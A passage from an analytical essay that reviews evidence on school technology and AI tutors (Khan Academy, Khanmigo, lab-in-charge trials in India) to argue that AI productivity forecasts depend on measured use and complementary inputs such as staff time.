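Governments have usually bought school technology without assigning it at random, so economists have had to look for fair comparisons afterwards. In the mid-1990s Israel used money from its state lottery to put computers into elementary and middle schools. In *New Evidence on Classroom Computers and Pupil Learning*, Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy (2002) compared schools that received the money with schools that did not. Teachers who got computers used them more in lessons, but scores did not rise, and in fourth-grade mathematics they appeared to fall. Many of the estimates were imprecise, and the design is weaker than random assignment.

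Cristia and colleagues list similar studies from the Netherlands, England and Colombia, which they say typically show no effect on mathematics or language. England is a partial exception, since Stephen Machin, Sandra McNally and Olmo Silva (2007) found that extra funding for computers there raised results in primary-school English.

In the United States, the E-rate subsidy has helped schools pay for internet connections since 1998. It covered between 20 and 90 per cent of the cost, with the highest rates for schools with the poorest pupils. *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (Goolsbee and Guryan, 2006) used these differences to study schools in California up to 2000. It found that the state by then had about two-thirds more connected classrooms than it would have had without the subsidy, but it found no significant effect on test scores.

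The subsidy connected schools, as Congress intended. It failed only when judged against a forecast that connections would soon raise scores. Its record also covers only the first few years, when few schools had much use for the internet. In Peru, the effects of school internet connections grew over several years.

The Los Angeles school district had a much larger and more visible failure. By 2013 American schools had bought 4.5 million iPads, according to Education Next's *Logged In, Tuned Out*. That year the district began a plan to give one to each of its roughly 650,000 pupils, loaded with lessons from the publisher Pearson. The expected cost, including the wireless networks the schools needed, was about $1.3 billion.

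Pearson had not finished the lessons when the district agreed to buy them. Within weeks of the first deliveries, pupils at several high schools had bypassed the security filters to browse freely. In August 2014 the superintendent, John Deasy, suspended the contract after the press published emails that his team had exchanged with Apple and Pearson before the bidding opened. He resigned that October.

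The episode offers no evidence about whether tablets help pupils learn, because there was no control group and the purchase collapsed before anyone could assess their effect. Productivity forecasts rarely allow for organisations paying for a technology and then abandoning it for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

### The wider research

Reviews that gather all the sound studies of school technology are a better guide to the base rate than a list of well-known failures, which would be misleading. Four such reviews exist, and they broadly agree.

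George Bulman and Robert Fairlie (*Technology and Education*, 2016) found mixed evidence on school technology programmes, with many null results. The main exceptions were in developing countries and in software for mathematics rather than language. They also pointed out that many of the programmes came with extra money or class time, which should have made a gain easier to find.

*Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta et al., 2020) concentrates on randomised trials. Giving pupils computers improved their computer skills but seldom their school results. Computer-assisted learning, software that sets and marks exercises and adjusts what comes next, did much better. About two-thirds of the trials of such software found significant gains, most of them in mathematics.

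In *EdTech in Developing Countries*, Daniel Rodriguez-Segura (2022) found a similar pattern in poorer countries. Devices alone did little, while software that let pupils work at their own pace and tools that improved teaching gave the best results. The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel, a group of researchers that advises governments on education spending, classed extra equipment on its own as a bad buy in its 2023 report.

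Some of the successes combine software with more teaching. Cueto and colleagues note that learning platforms have had more positive results when pupils used them after school, in additional instruction time. Mindspark, an Indian programme that combines software with small-group teaching in after-school centres, is a prominent example. In these cases the gain comes from the software and the extra teaching together, so a school that bought only the software could not expect as large a gain.

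A reasonable expectation for mathematics software is a gain of 0.05 to 0.20 SD, which would move a middle pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and the 58th. The upper end is larger than the effect of most educational programmes, according to Kraft's review. The sixth-grade mathematics result in the federal trial, 0.07 SD, is near the lower end, so it fits the wider research better than the label "no significant effect" suggests.

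### Predicted and measured gains

Few of these programmes came with a predicted gain in learning. For the federal trial, the averages in Murphy's review can serve as the forecast, since a well-informed buyer could have read them at the time. The measured gain was about a sixth of that forecast in sixth-grade mathematics and less than a tenth in reading.

Shrinking AI forecasts by the same proportions would be wrong, because Murphy's averages came partly from small or badly controlled studies and the workplace trials behind Acemoglu's 27 per cent are sounder. The comparison is still a reason to check how many of the studies behind a forecast had a proper control group and who funded them.

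| Programme | Design | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, laptops after 15 months | Lottery, 319 schools | No figure | 0.003 SD |
| Peru, laptops over ten years | Lottery, 531 schools | No figure | −0.04 SD in mathematics and −0.06 SD in reading, neither significant |
| US federal trial, reading software | Lottery among teachers within schools | 0.35 SD | 0.03 SD in first grade, 0.02 SD in fourth, neither significant |
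| US federal trial, mathematics software | Lottery among teachers within schools | 0.45 SD | 0.07 SD in sixth grade and slightly below the control group in algebra, neither significant |
| Israel, school computers | Funded schools against unfunded ones | No figure | No gain, and an apparent loss in fourth-grade mathematics |
| E-rate, school internet | Californian schools with different rates of subsidy | No figure | No significant gain, with two-thirds more connected classrooms |
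| Los Angeles, iPads | No control group | No figure | No estimate |
| Mathematics software generally | Trials in the reviews | 2 SD (Corbett's claim for computer tutors) | Typically 0.05 to 0.20 SD |

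## Count use instead of access

Companies that sell school software usually publish the gain for pupils who used it as recommended. A school needs to know how many of its pupils used the software, and for how long, to turn that into an average gain across all of them. Forecasters need the same information about AI, but many of the best-known adoption figures count firms that have bought it or workers who have tried it.

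### The 5 per cent who practise

Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem*, in Education Next, collects several of these claims. A 2022 study by three Khan Academy researchers, covering pupils in 99 school districts, reported a gain of 0.26 SD for those who used Khan Academy's mathematics exercises for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week. Studies of three similar programs, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, reported gains of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.14 SD, again for pupils who used them as recommended. Only 4.7 per cent of pupils in the Khan Academy study used the exercises that much, and Holt says the share was similarly low for the other products.

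If everyone else gained nothing, the average effect across all pupils was:

0.047 × 0.26 = 0.012 SD

This would lift the median pupil by about half a percentile point. A district that expected 0.26 SD from its licences would have overestimated the gain by a factor of about twenty, even though the published figure was accurate for the pupils it described.

The calculation is a useful first check, but it probably overstates the software's effect on heavy users and understates its effect on everyone else. Heavy users would probably have scored better than other pupils even without the software. Hilary Yamtich, a teacher in Oakland who ran her own study, told Holt that motivated pupils are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy. A study in Washington, DC, found that the heaviest users of Zearn, another mathematics platform, were more likely to come from high-income areas.

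Income and motivation don't fully explain why some pupils use the software more than others. Khan Academy's researchers saw no particular pattern across groups of pupils, and a Harvard study of DreamBox traced differences in use more to teachers and schools than to pupils' preferences. But a teacher who gets a whole class to practise every week may well be better at other parts of the job too, so the heavy users would still be a selected group.

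### What an hour of practice adds

Eames, Brunskill and colleagues (2026) give a fairer estimate in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*. They followed about 200,000 American pupils from year to year between 2021 and 2023, and compared the same pupils' progress in classrooms that used Khan Academy a lot and in classrooms that used it little. Pupils who moved from a low-use classroom to a high-use one tended to score better, according to Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. Comparing pupils with themselves removes much of the selection problem, because a pupil's motivation and family background mostly stay the same when she changes class.

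Scores rose roughly in proportion to practice, by about 0.0047 SD for each hour of practice over a year. Stanford computer scientist Emma Brunskill explains in the university's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* that she had expected pupils to need some minimum amount before they benefited at all.

The average pupil practised for eleven minutes a week, or 6.6 hours over a 36-week school year. At this rate, that adds 0.031 SD, more than twice the 0.012 SD in Holt's calculation. A pupil who just meets the recommendation of thirty minutes a week practises for 18 hours and gains 0.085 SD, about a third of the 0.26 SD that Khan Academy reported. A gain of 0.26 SD would take 55 hours a year, or about an hour and a half a week. Some pupils who met the recommendation probably practised well beyond the minimum, but selection more likely explains most of the gap.

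When gains are proportional to hours, the average effect has a simpler formula:

average effect = average hours per pupil × gain per hour

Average use has to include the pupils who never log in. Three pupils who each practise for ten minutes a week then add as much to a school's results as one who practises for thirty, so a count of pupils above some threshold discards most of the information.

This was not a randomised trial, so other differences between classrooms could still explain part of the result. Two of the five researchers work for Khan Academy, and Brunskill sits on its research advisory board. The data cover only up to about 30 hours of use a year, so they cannot show what would happen if pupils did most of a mathematics course on the software. Weaker pupils gained less per hour, although gains were more even when the researchers counted skills mastered instead of time. In the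 classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently, an hour was associated with a gain of 0.0086 SD.

### An AI tutor in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) has since tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, more strictly, in a randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Philip Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto, had also worked on the study of 200,000 pupils.

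The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. A lottery in each school assigned one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other mathematics software. The programme went to 28 school grades, and 25 did not get it. Khanmigo offers hints and asks questions but does not give answers. For most of the trial, pupils opened it by clicking an icon next to the exercise.

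Because pupils had to attend the sessions, they practised far more than most Khan Academy users. They averaged about 30 minutes a week, including pupils who had left the remedial sessions, and in the second year those still attending averaged 45. The timetable allowed for more than two hours a week, but cancelled sessions, tests and absences took up much of the rest.

Over the two years, the programme raised scores by an average of about 0.06 SD a year on the test the district already gave every term. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.08 SD in the second, when the average pupil practised for 10.8 hours instead of 5.7. The second-year gain is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the two-year average is significant only at 10 per cent.

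These intent-to-treat effects include pupils who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the sample because dropping these successes would have made the programme look worse than it was. In the second year, pupils in the programme spent only about 61 per cent of their terms in the sessions. Dividing the 0.084 SD gain by that share gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of participation.

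Sal Khan considers 0.14 SD the real result and thinks the smaller figures understate it. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he stresses that the control pupils were often using rival software, so the trial measured what Khan Academy adds to the district's existing practice. That is a fair point, and the gain over no software could be larger. But he also describes the 0.14 as the gain among pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low did not compare those pupils. They rescaled the average effect, which assumes that the programme did nothing for pupils once they had left. If pupils kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high. A similar district deciding whether to buy the software should expect 0.06 to 0.08 SD, because some of its pupils will leave the sessions too. That is still a good return at about $15 a pupil per year.

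The measured gain of 0.08 SD was about the same as the gain from Khan Academy without AI. At the rates Eames and colleagues found before Khanmigo was part of the software, 10.8 hours of practice would add 0.05 SD in an average classroom and 0.09 SD in an efficient one.

The message logs offer a likely reason. Oreopoulos and Low matched them to exercise records for 563 pupils in the second year:

| What pupils did with Khanmigo | Share |
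|---|---|
| Pupils who messaged it at least once | 96% |
| Practice days on which the median pupil messaged it | 33% |
| Exercise sessions with a mistake in which the median pupil messaged it | 17% |
| Messages containing a mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |

Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions were the largest group of messages, at 39 per cent. Another 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13 per cent were replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer. Some pupils asked for jokes or raps. The bare answers are hard to interpret because a pupil who types only a number may be doing what the tutor asked.

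The trial cannot separate Khanmigo's effect from that of the exercises, because the lottery changed both at once. Among pupils in the programme, those who mastered more skills gained more, but those who chatted more did not gain more than others who mastered the same number of skills. Pupils chose how much to chat, though, so this comparison has the same weakness as the figures for recommended use. Oreopoulos and Low also ran a one-class experiment in the district that randomised access to an AI tutor. The tutor helped pupils get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and too imprecise to be sure of.

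The choice of test is another weakness. Khan Academy uses pupils' scores on the district's test to select their exercises, so the practice may suit that test unusually well. Tennessee's annual exam would provide a check, but the results were not yet final in August 2026.

Low use also makes the trial weak evidence about how good an AI tutor could be. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which Harvard undergraduates learned about twice as much physics from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class. Every student used that tutor because it was the lesson, whereas pupils in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help each time they got stuck.

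Khan Academy has reached a similar view. In the article that the Miami Herald republished, Khan asked the interviewer to imagine him sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for pupils to come to him: "Some will; most won't." Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, said pupils are not good at asking questions. Khan now thinks "our biggest lever is really investing in the human systems".

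In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor's window open by default, but the logs show no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages. Khan says all its partner districts will use the redesigned version, with the tutor built into the exercises, this school year. The redesign reached them after the trial had ended, so the Tennessee results do not cover it.

### Reminding teachers to log in

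Reminders are the cheapest way to raise use. Angela Duckworth, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues tested them on 140,000 teachers who used Zearn, a platform that about a quarter of American elementary pupils use. According to The 74's *Math Study Shows Difficulty in Motivating Teachers to Change Behaviors*, they wrote 15 kinds of email asking teachers to log in each week and check their pupils' progress. Some offered teaching tips or raffle tickets, and others had endorsements from the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the novelist Judy Blume. A control group got a simple weekly email.

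Over four weeks, pupils whose teachers received any of the 15 kinds of email completed 1.9 per cent more lessons on average than pupils in the control group. The most effective email told teachers that an updated report on their own pupils was ready, and raised the number of lessons completed by 5 per cent. Emails featuring celebrities made almost no difference. The effects lasted for at least eight weeks after the emails stopped.

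If 5 per cent more lessons meant 5 per cent more practice, a pupil who practised for six hours a year would do an extra 18 minutes. At Khan Academy's rate, this would add about 0.0014 SD. The emails cost almost nothing, so they may still be worth sending.

Zearn's staff, a sample of elementary teachers and the behavioural scientists who designed the emails had all forecast how much the emails would increase use. The actual effect was at least 30 times smaller than they expected, even though they knew the product, the teachers or the research on changing behaviour.

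Setting aside supervised time works much better. In Tennessee, it raised practice from almost nothing to half an hour a week. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports an increase in India from 7 minutes a week to 47.

### How much American firms and workers use AI

The measure of AI adoption most like a count of school licences is a count of companies that pay for AI. Ramp, whose software manages other firms' spending, can see which of its customers buy AI products. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 per cent did in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes this result as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample. Benaich points out that a company can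 pay for a subscription its staff rarely use, or use free tools.

The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For firms with at least 250 employees, Willison (2026) calculates a recent average of 40.7 per cent in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

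A firm can truthfully answer yes if a few people in one department used AI once, so this figure is still closer to a measure of access than of use. The series is also hard to compare over time because the question has changed. Before November 2025 it covered only the production of goods or services. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the question has used the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI.

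Surveys of workers give higher figures than the Census survey of firms, partly because large firms are more likely to use AI and employ so many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

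Many workers who use AI at work use it only occasionally. In March 2026, 55 per cent of workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of these, 30 per cent had not used it at all in the previous week and 24 per cent had used it every day. So about 38 per cent of all workers had used it that week, and 13 per cent had used it daily. Gallup also found that 13 per cent used it daily, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026).

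The best measure of use is hours. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports that in August 2026 workers spent 5.3 per cent of all working hours using generative AI and thought it saved them 2.1 per cent. In the second quarter, the figures were 6.3 and 2.2 per cent, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The share of workers using it also fell, from 45 to 40.5 per cent. A single survey is not enough to tell whether use declined or the sample happened to differ.

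| What the figure counts | Latest figure | Nearest equivalent in schools |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp customers that paid for an AI product | 55.9% | Schools that bought licences |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Schools where anyone logged in |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | Pupils who have tried the tutor |
| Working hours spent using it | 5.3% | Minutes of practice, averaged over all pupils |
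| Working hours saved | 2.1% | Intent-to-treat effect, if pupils estimated their own gains |

The Census Bureau's survey gives a rough check on the hours saved. It asked workers who had used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. If "more than four" is counted as about six hours, these workers saved roughly two hours each on average. Spread over all workers, this is about 2 per cent of a 40-hour week. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates, though, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

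Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. In some jobs, use is far below the level implied by researchers' estimates of exposure. The estimates imply that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17 per cent do, probably because of privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Use exceeds the estimates in other jobs, such as computer repair, where 76 per cent of workers use AI. Workers who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, which suggests that people will use it more widely in their work as they gain experience.

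Counting hours does not always lower a forecast. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will be used in 4.6 per cent of the economy's work (20 per cent × 23 per cent) after ten years, but workers already report using it for 5.3 per cent of their hours. That reported share is nearly four times the 1.4 per cent from which Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios. The measures differ, since an hour with an assistant open may include work it barely helped with, and shares of hours are not shares of GDP. Still, the low estimates of use now look too low, while reported use remains far below Aghion and Bunel's 30 per cent.

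The survey alone is not enough to calculate a diffusion share, which also depends on how much work is exposed to AI. If 20 per cent of work is exposed, using AI for 5.3 per cent of hours means that people use it for about 27 per cent of the work it could do. If 60 per cent is exposed, the figure is 9 per cent. A forecaster can avoid this problem by projecting the share of hours forward instead of guessing exposure and diffusion separately.

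## List the inputs the technology depends on

In the Indian trial, every school had the same free software, Khan Academy, but having staff run the sessions raised practice from 7 to 47 minutes a week. Complementary inputs are things such as staff time, training or a changed timetable that increase a technology's benefits. A forecast will be too high if it applies the saving found in organisations with these inputs to organisations without them.

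Economists define complementarity by comparing four situations. Let Y(1,1) be the outcome with both the technology and the other input, Y(1,0) the outcome with the technology alone, Y(0,1) the outcome with the other input alone, and Y(0,0) the outcome with neither. The two are complements if:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) > Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

The left side is the gain from the technology when the other input is present, and the right side is the gain when it is absent. The invented test scores below are in standard deviations, relative to a school with neither software nor a supervisor.

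| | No supervisor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 0 | 0.10 |
| Software | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Software adds 0.05 SD in a school without a supervisor and 0.30 SD in a school with one. A supervisor adds 0.10 SD without software and 0.35 SD with it. Either way, the extra 0.25 SD requires both inputs. The software therefore has no fixed share of the combined 0.40 SD gain, because its contribution depends on which input the school had first.

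Two inputs are substitutes if each adds less when the other is present. Marking software, for example, might add 0.20 SD where nobody marks homework but only 0.05 SD where an assistant already does.

Schools often replace one input with another, for example by cancelling a lesson to make room for software. A trial of such a swap compares Y(1,0) with Y(0,1), the outcomes when pupils get only one of the two inputs. It shows which input helps pupils more in that hour, but it cannot show on its own whether the two would work better together.

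### Staff to run the sessions in India

Khan Academy had been in the state boarding schools of Uttar Pradesh for nearly two years before the trial. Teachers had training and a helpline, and schools that used it a lot could win awards. Yet in the school year before the trial, only 44 per cent of the 27,309 registered pupils opened it at least once. Power and internet connections sometimes failed, and registering pupils was fiddly. Oreopoulos and colleagues think the main reason for the low use was that teachers were not convinced and had other programmes competing for their time.

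In August 2024 a lottery gave 28 of 83 schools a "lab-in-charge", a contractor who worked there two to four days a week. Lab-in-charges scheduled two Khan Academy sessions a week for each class and chose the exercises. They taught pupils to use the tablets, kept them off games and reported power cuts. Pupils who practised every week could win badges, medals and earphones. The other 55 schools kept the software and could see their own usage data.

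After 31 weeks, pupils in the schools with a lab-in-charge scored 0.44 SD higher in mathematics. This estimate leaves out six schools where the first test showed signs of cheating. Four of those six were among the five programme schools that gave up because they lacked devices, internet or support. With all six included, the gain is 0.33 SD, and the true effect probably lies between about 0.1 and 0.55. A government planning a rollout should use the 0.33 figure, because some of its schools would give up too. Caution is also warranted because more than four in ten registered pupils in each group missed the final test, and one of the three researchers works for Khan Academy.

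The extra practice time explains only part of the gain. Pupils in the supported schools practised for about 21 hours more over the 31 weeks, which would add only 0.10 SD at the average American rate of 0.0047 SD an hour. But the staff also made each hour more productive. J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarises randomised trials, reports in *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes* that pupils with a lab-in-charge mastered nearly three skills per hour of practice, compared with two in the control schools. Raising the American rate by half to match gives only 0.15 SD. Eighth-graders in the state are about four grades below their level, so the rest of the gain may come from practice at the right level helping them more. Some may also come from adult attention that had little to do with the software.

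No school got a lab-in-charge without Khan Academy, so the trial fills only the bottom row of the two-by-two table. Staff added 0.33 to 0.44 SD where the software was present. Staff and software are complements if the same person would have added less without the software. The gain would probably have been much smaller, because someone hired to run tablet sessions would have little to do without tablets. But an adult who sat with pupils while they did exercises on paper might well have raised scores too.

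### Software in place of a lesson

*Complement or Substitute?* (Linden 2008) reports two trials of the same software in primary schools run by a non-profit organisation in Ahmedabad, in the Indian state of Gujarat. In one trial, second- and third-graders used the software for an hour a day during school, in place of normal lessons. In the other, pupils in different schools used it for an hour a day after school. After a year, the pupils who used it during school scored 0.57 standard deviations lower than the control group in mathematics, and those who used it after school scored 0.28 higher.

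These results fill three of the four cells, with the normal lesson as the other input. If the control group's score, Y(0,1), is set to zero, then Y(1,0) is −0.57 and Y(1,1) is 0.28. The missing cell is an hour with no lesson and no software. By the definition, software and lesson are complements unless the software alone raises scores by more than 0.28 SD over that empty hour. A gain that large seems unlikely, because the software was designed to reinforce what pupils had already learned in class. But the calculation combines two trials in different schools, so it is only a rough test.

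The after-school pupils also got an extra hour of mathematics a day, which could have raised their scores even without the technology. A trial in El Salvador separated the effect of extra lessons from that of the technology. Ferman, Finamor and Lima (2021) report in *Are Public Schools in Developing Countries Ready to Integrate EdTech* that extra lessons with Khan Academy raised scores by 0.21 SD, only 0.09 SD more than the same number of extra lessons without technology. So the extra hours accounted for more than half of the gain.

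Software sessions can replace lessons without reducing learning. In Uttar Pradesh, pupils gained even though the sessions took up ordinary school time. The sessions used Khan Academy, which, unlike the Gujarat software, adjusts exercises to each pupil's level, and a lab-in-charge was there to supervise.

*Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Halim and colleagues, 2022) reports two trials in Pakistani middle schools. In one, teachers used short videos by expert presenters in their lessons, and after four months mathematics and science scores were 0.3 SD higher. In the other, pupils got similar material on their own tablets, and scores fell. The trials also used different equipment, and a personal tablet offers more distractions than a video shown to the whole class, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the teachers.

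Ferman and colleagues tested Khan Academy in 157 Brazilian public schools in 2017. Fifth- or ninth-graders had one 50-minute mathematics lesson a week in the computer room instead of the classroom. The Lemann Foundation, a Brazilian charity, trained the teachers for a day and sent staff to help them. It also gave computers to every school that had fewer than one for every two pupils. Pupils liked mathematics slightly more, but on average their scores did not rise.

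The average may hide two opposite effects. J-PAL's *The Impact of an Online Math Learning Platform on Test Scores* reports a gain of 0.081 SD where each pupil had a computer. Where two pupils shared one, each spent half the lesson on other work, and their scores fell below the control group's. The lottery did not decide which schools had enough computers, so Ferman and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. If it is right, the missing input is a computer for each pupil. About 90 per cent of pupils in Brazil's public elementary schools are in classes with more pupils than the computer room has computers.

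They also found that faulty internet connections, which cut pupils' time on the software by a similar amount, did much less harm than sharing computers. Lost time alone therefore doesn't explain the harm from sharing. Half a lesson on the software may be too short to be useful, or the work pupils did while waiting for a computer may have been worse than a normal lesson.

### Coaches in Texas and tutors in Toronto

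The Indian programme brought in an extra person to run the sessions. A cheaper option is to help the existing teacher. *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this in Arlington, Texas, with 224 mathematics teachers who had volunteered. Half of them, chosen by lottery, got a coach for the 2021–22 school year. The 33 coaches, mostly university students, met teachers online for about half an hour a week to help them set goals, assign Khan Academy exercises and spot pupils who were falling behind.

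Across grades 3 to 8, pupils of coached teachers did not score significantly higher on the state test. In grades 3 to 6 they scored 0.17 SD higher, or 0.12 SD after adjusting for differences between the pupils. In grades 7 and 8 the estimate was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance. Pupils practiced for 35 minutes a week in grades 3 to 6 and 8 minutes a week in grades 7 and 8.

All grades received the same coaching, but younger pupils had 70 minutes of mathematics a day and one teacher who could move lessons around, while older pupils had 50 minutes and changed teachers. Coaches could not add time to the school day. The timetable is a plausible explanation for the difference in practice between the two age groups. But the researchers reported the groups separately because practice had differed so much, which makes the gain in grades 3 to 6 weaker evidence than a gain across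 all grades would have been.

The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.12 to 0.22 SD and omits the result for all grades together. The 0.22 comes from a one-week experiment in Nashville, which compared pupils' scores on a topic they had just practised with their scores on one they had not. Like Bloom's experiments, it provides little evidence about a year of ordinary teaching.

Pupils' practice time also varied widely among coached teachers. Those whose pupils practised most had usually fixed a time for it, such as the first twenty minutes of the day, and followed up with pupils who fell behind. One explained her results by saying, "Maybe I just have an expectation that it gets done." Teachers new to Khan Academy were no less likely to reach 35 minutes of pupil practice a week.

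A complementary input can also go unused. Oreopoulos, Dong and Low (2026), in *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning*, offered free online tutoring to struggling pupils in Toronto whose teachers already had coaches. A university volunteer watched each pupil work through the assigned exercises for about an hour a week outside school hours. In the first year, parents had to open an account on an outside website and book the sessions themselves, and only 45 per cent of the pupils offered a tutor attended any sessions. In the second year, parents filled in a single form and pupils had a standing weekly appointment, and the share rose to 83 per cent.

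Even then, pupils who had started came in only about two weeks out of five. The offer raised practice by about ten minutes a week and test scores by 0.055 SD, with a likely range from −0.09 to 0.20, which is consistent with either a small gain or no gain.

In their 2025 review, *Education Technology*, Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos conclude that most of the impact of education technology programmes comes from a school's ability to get students to practise regularly at the right level, more than from the content it buys. The trials mostly support this, but they are not independent of the review or of each other. Oreopoulos worked on the trials in India, Texas and Toronto, which all used Khan Academy. Other teams' evidence from Gujarat, Pakistan and Brazil points in the same direction, though less precisely.

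### Who supplied the inputs and what they cost

In most of these trials, someone other than the school supplied part of what the software needed.

| Programme | Inputs besides the software | Who supplied them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | Part-time staff to run sessions, with tablets and internet | The research team hired the staff, and schools had the rest | $14 per pupil for seven months, without the tablets and internet |
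| Gujarat, after school | An extra hour a day | The non-profit that ran the schools | About $9 to $13 per pupil for the whole gain |
| Brazil | Teacher training, support visits, extra computers and a weekly lesson | The Lemann Foundation, and schools gave up the lesson | Free to the schools, apart from the lesson |
| Texas | 33 coaches and lesson time | The researchers, and schools gave the time | Up to $600 per teacher, plus the coaches |
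| Toronto | Tutors for an hour a week | University students | Unpaid, but staff had to recruit, check and match them |

The Gujarat figure comes from J-PAL's *Complement or Substitute?*, which puts the cost at $3.22 to $4.59 for each tenth of a standard deviation. In Uttar Pradesh, 61 per cent of the money went on the lab-in-charges' pay and training, 22 per cent on management and 17 per cent on monitoring and prizes. The researchers excluded seven schools before the lottery for reporting too little equipment. The $14 therefore applies only to schools that had already paid for tablets and a connection, and it reflects Indian wages.

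In Texas, each teacher taught about 49 pupils, so the payments to teachers alone came to as much as $12 per pupil. That is nearly as much as the $15 that Khan Academy with its AI tutor cost in Tennessee. Some inputs were not in any budget. Several Texas teachers rewarded practice with sweets, stickers or gift cards, and one said she paid for them "out of my own pocket".

A forecast that counts only the time AI saves its users leaves out the cost of other inputs, such as supervision. Suppose an assistant saves a clerk five hours a week, and a supervisor on twice the clerk's wage spends an hour a week checking the results. The firm's net saving is three hours of the clerk's pay, 40 per cent less than a trial that timed only the clerk would show.

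The need for complementary inputs also weakens Aghion and Bunel's argument that cheaper computing will make AI worth using on many more tasks. If computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, they will be 92 per cent lower after ten years. But if computing is 30 per cent of the cost of using AI on a task, and staff time for setup and checking is the other 70 per cent, the total cost falls by only 28 per cent unless the task also takes less staff time. Khan Academy was free for the schools of Uttar Pradesh, but without staff to run it, pupils used it for only seven minutes a week.

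Sellers of a technology that depends on other inputs can always blame a disappointing result on an input the buyer failed to provide. In Peru's laptop programme, for example, many teachers never got the planned training. Buyers can guard against this excuse by listing the required inputs before the rollout, with a supplier and a price for each. If the technology doesn't produce the expected gain even with those inputs in place, it has failed.

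### Computers and reorganisation in firms

Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2002) found a similar pattern among large American firms in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Computers were most clearly associated with higher productivity in firms that had also given more decisions to teams and individual workers. These firms also tended to employ more skilled staff. However, they had chosen both the computers and the reorganisation, so good management might explain some of the higher productivity.

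Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) found that American multinationals in Europe got more out of their computers than other multinationals there did. When an American company took over a European establishment, the productivity of that establishment's computers rose. Takeovers by other multinationals had no such effect. The researchers traced most of the American advantage to stricter practices in hiring, promotion and pay. Comparing the same workplace before and after a takeover removes many fixed differences between firms. But buyers choose which establishments to take over, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

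Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, review studies of what the gains from generative AI depend on, without adding new data. One is the customer-service study that Acemoglu used, whose later version reports an average gain of 15 per cent, with about 36 per cent for the least skilled workers and very little for the most experienced. By the definition above, AI and experience are substitutes in that job, because the gain from AI is smaller for experienced workers. A firm full of experienced staff should therefore expect much less than 15 per cent.

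Another study gave AI to management consultants. On a task that the AI was bad at, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't. Cho and colleagues infer that skill becomes a complement to AI on such tasks, because skilled workers are more likely to notice its mistakes. If they are right, a firm that uses AI to get by with fewer experienced people will gain on some tasks and lose on others.

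There is evidence from several countries that AI adoption is concentrated in large firms that were already productive, and that skilled workers, data and well-organised processes affect how much those firms gain. This evidence has the same weakness as the similar computer studies, because the firms were better to begin with. The customer-service and consulting studies compared workers with and without AI, but neither reorganised some workplaces and left others alone, so they cannot show how much reorganisation adds.

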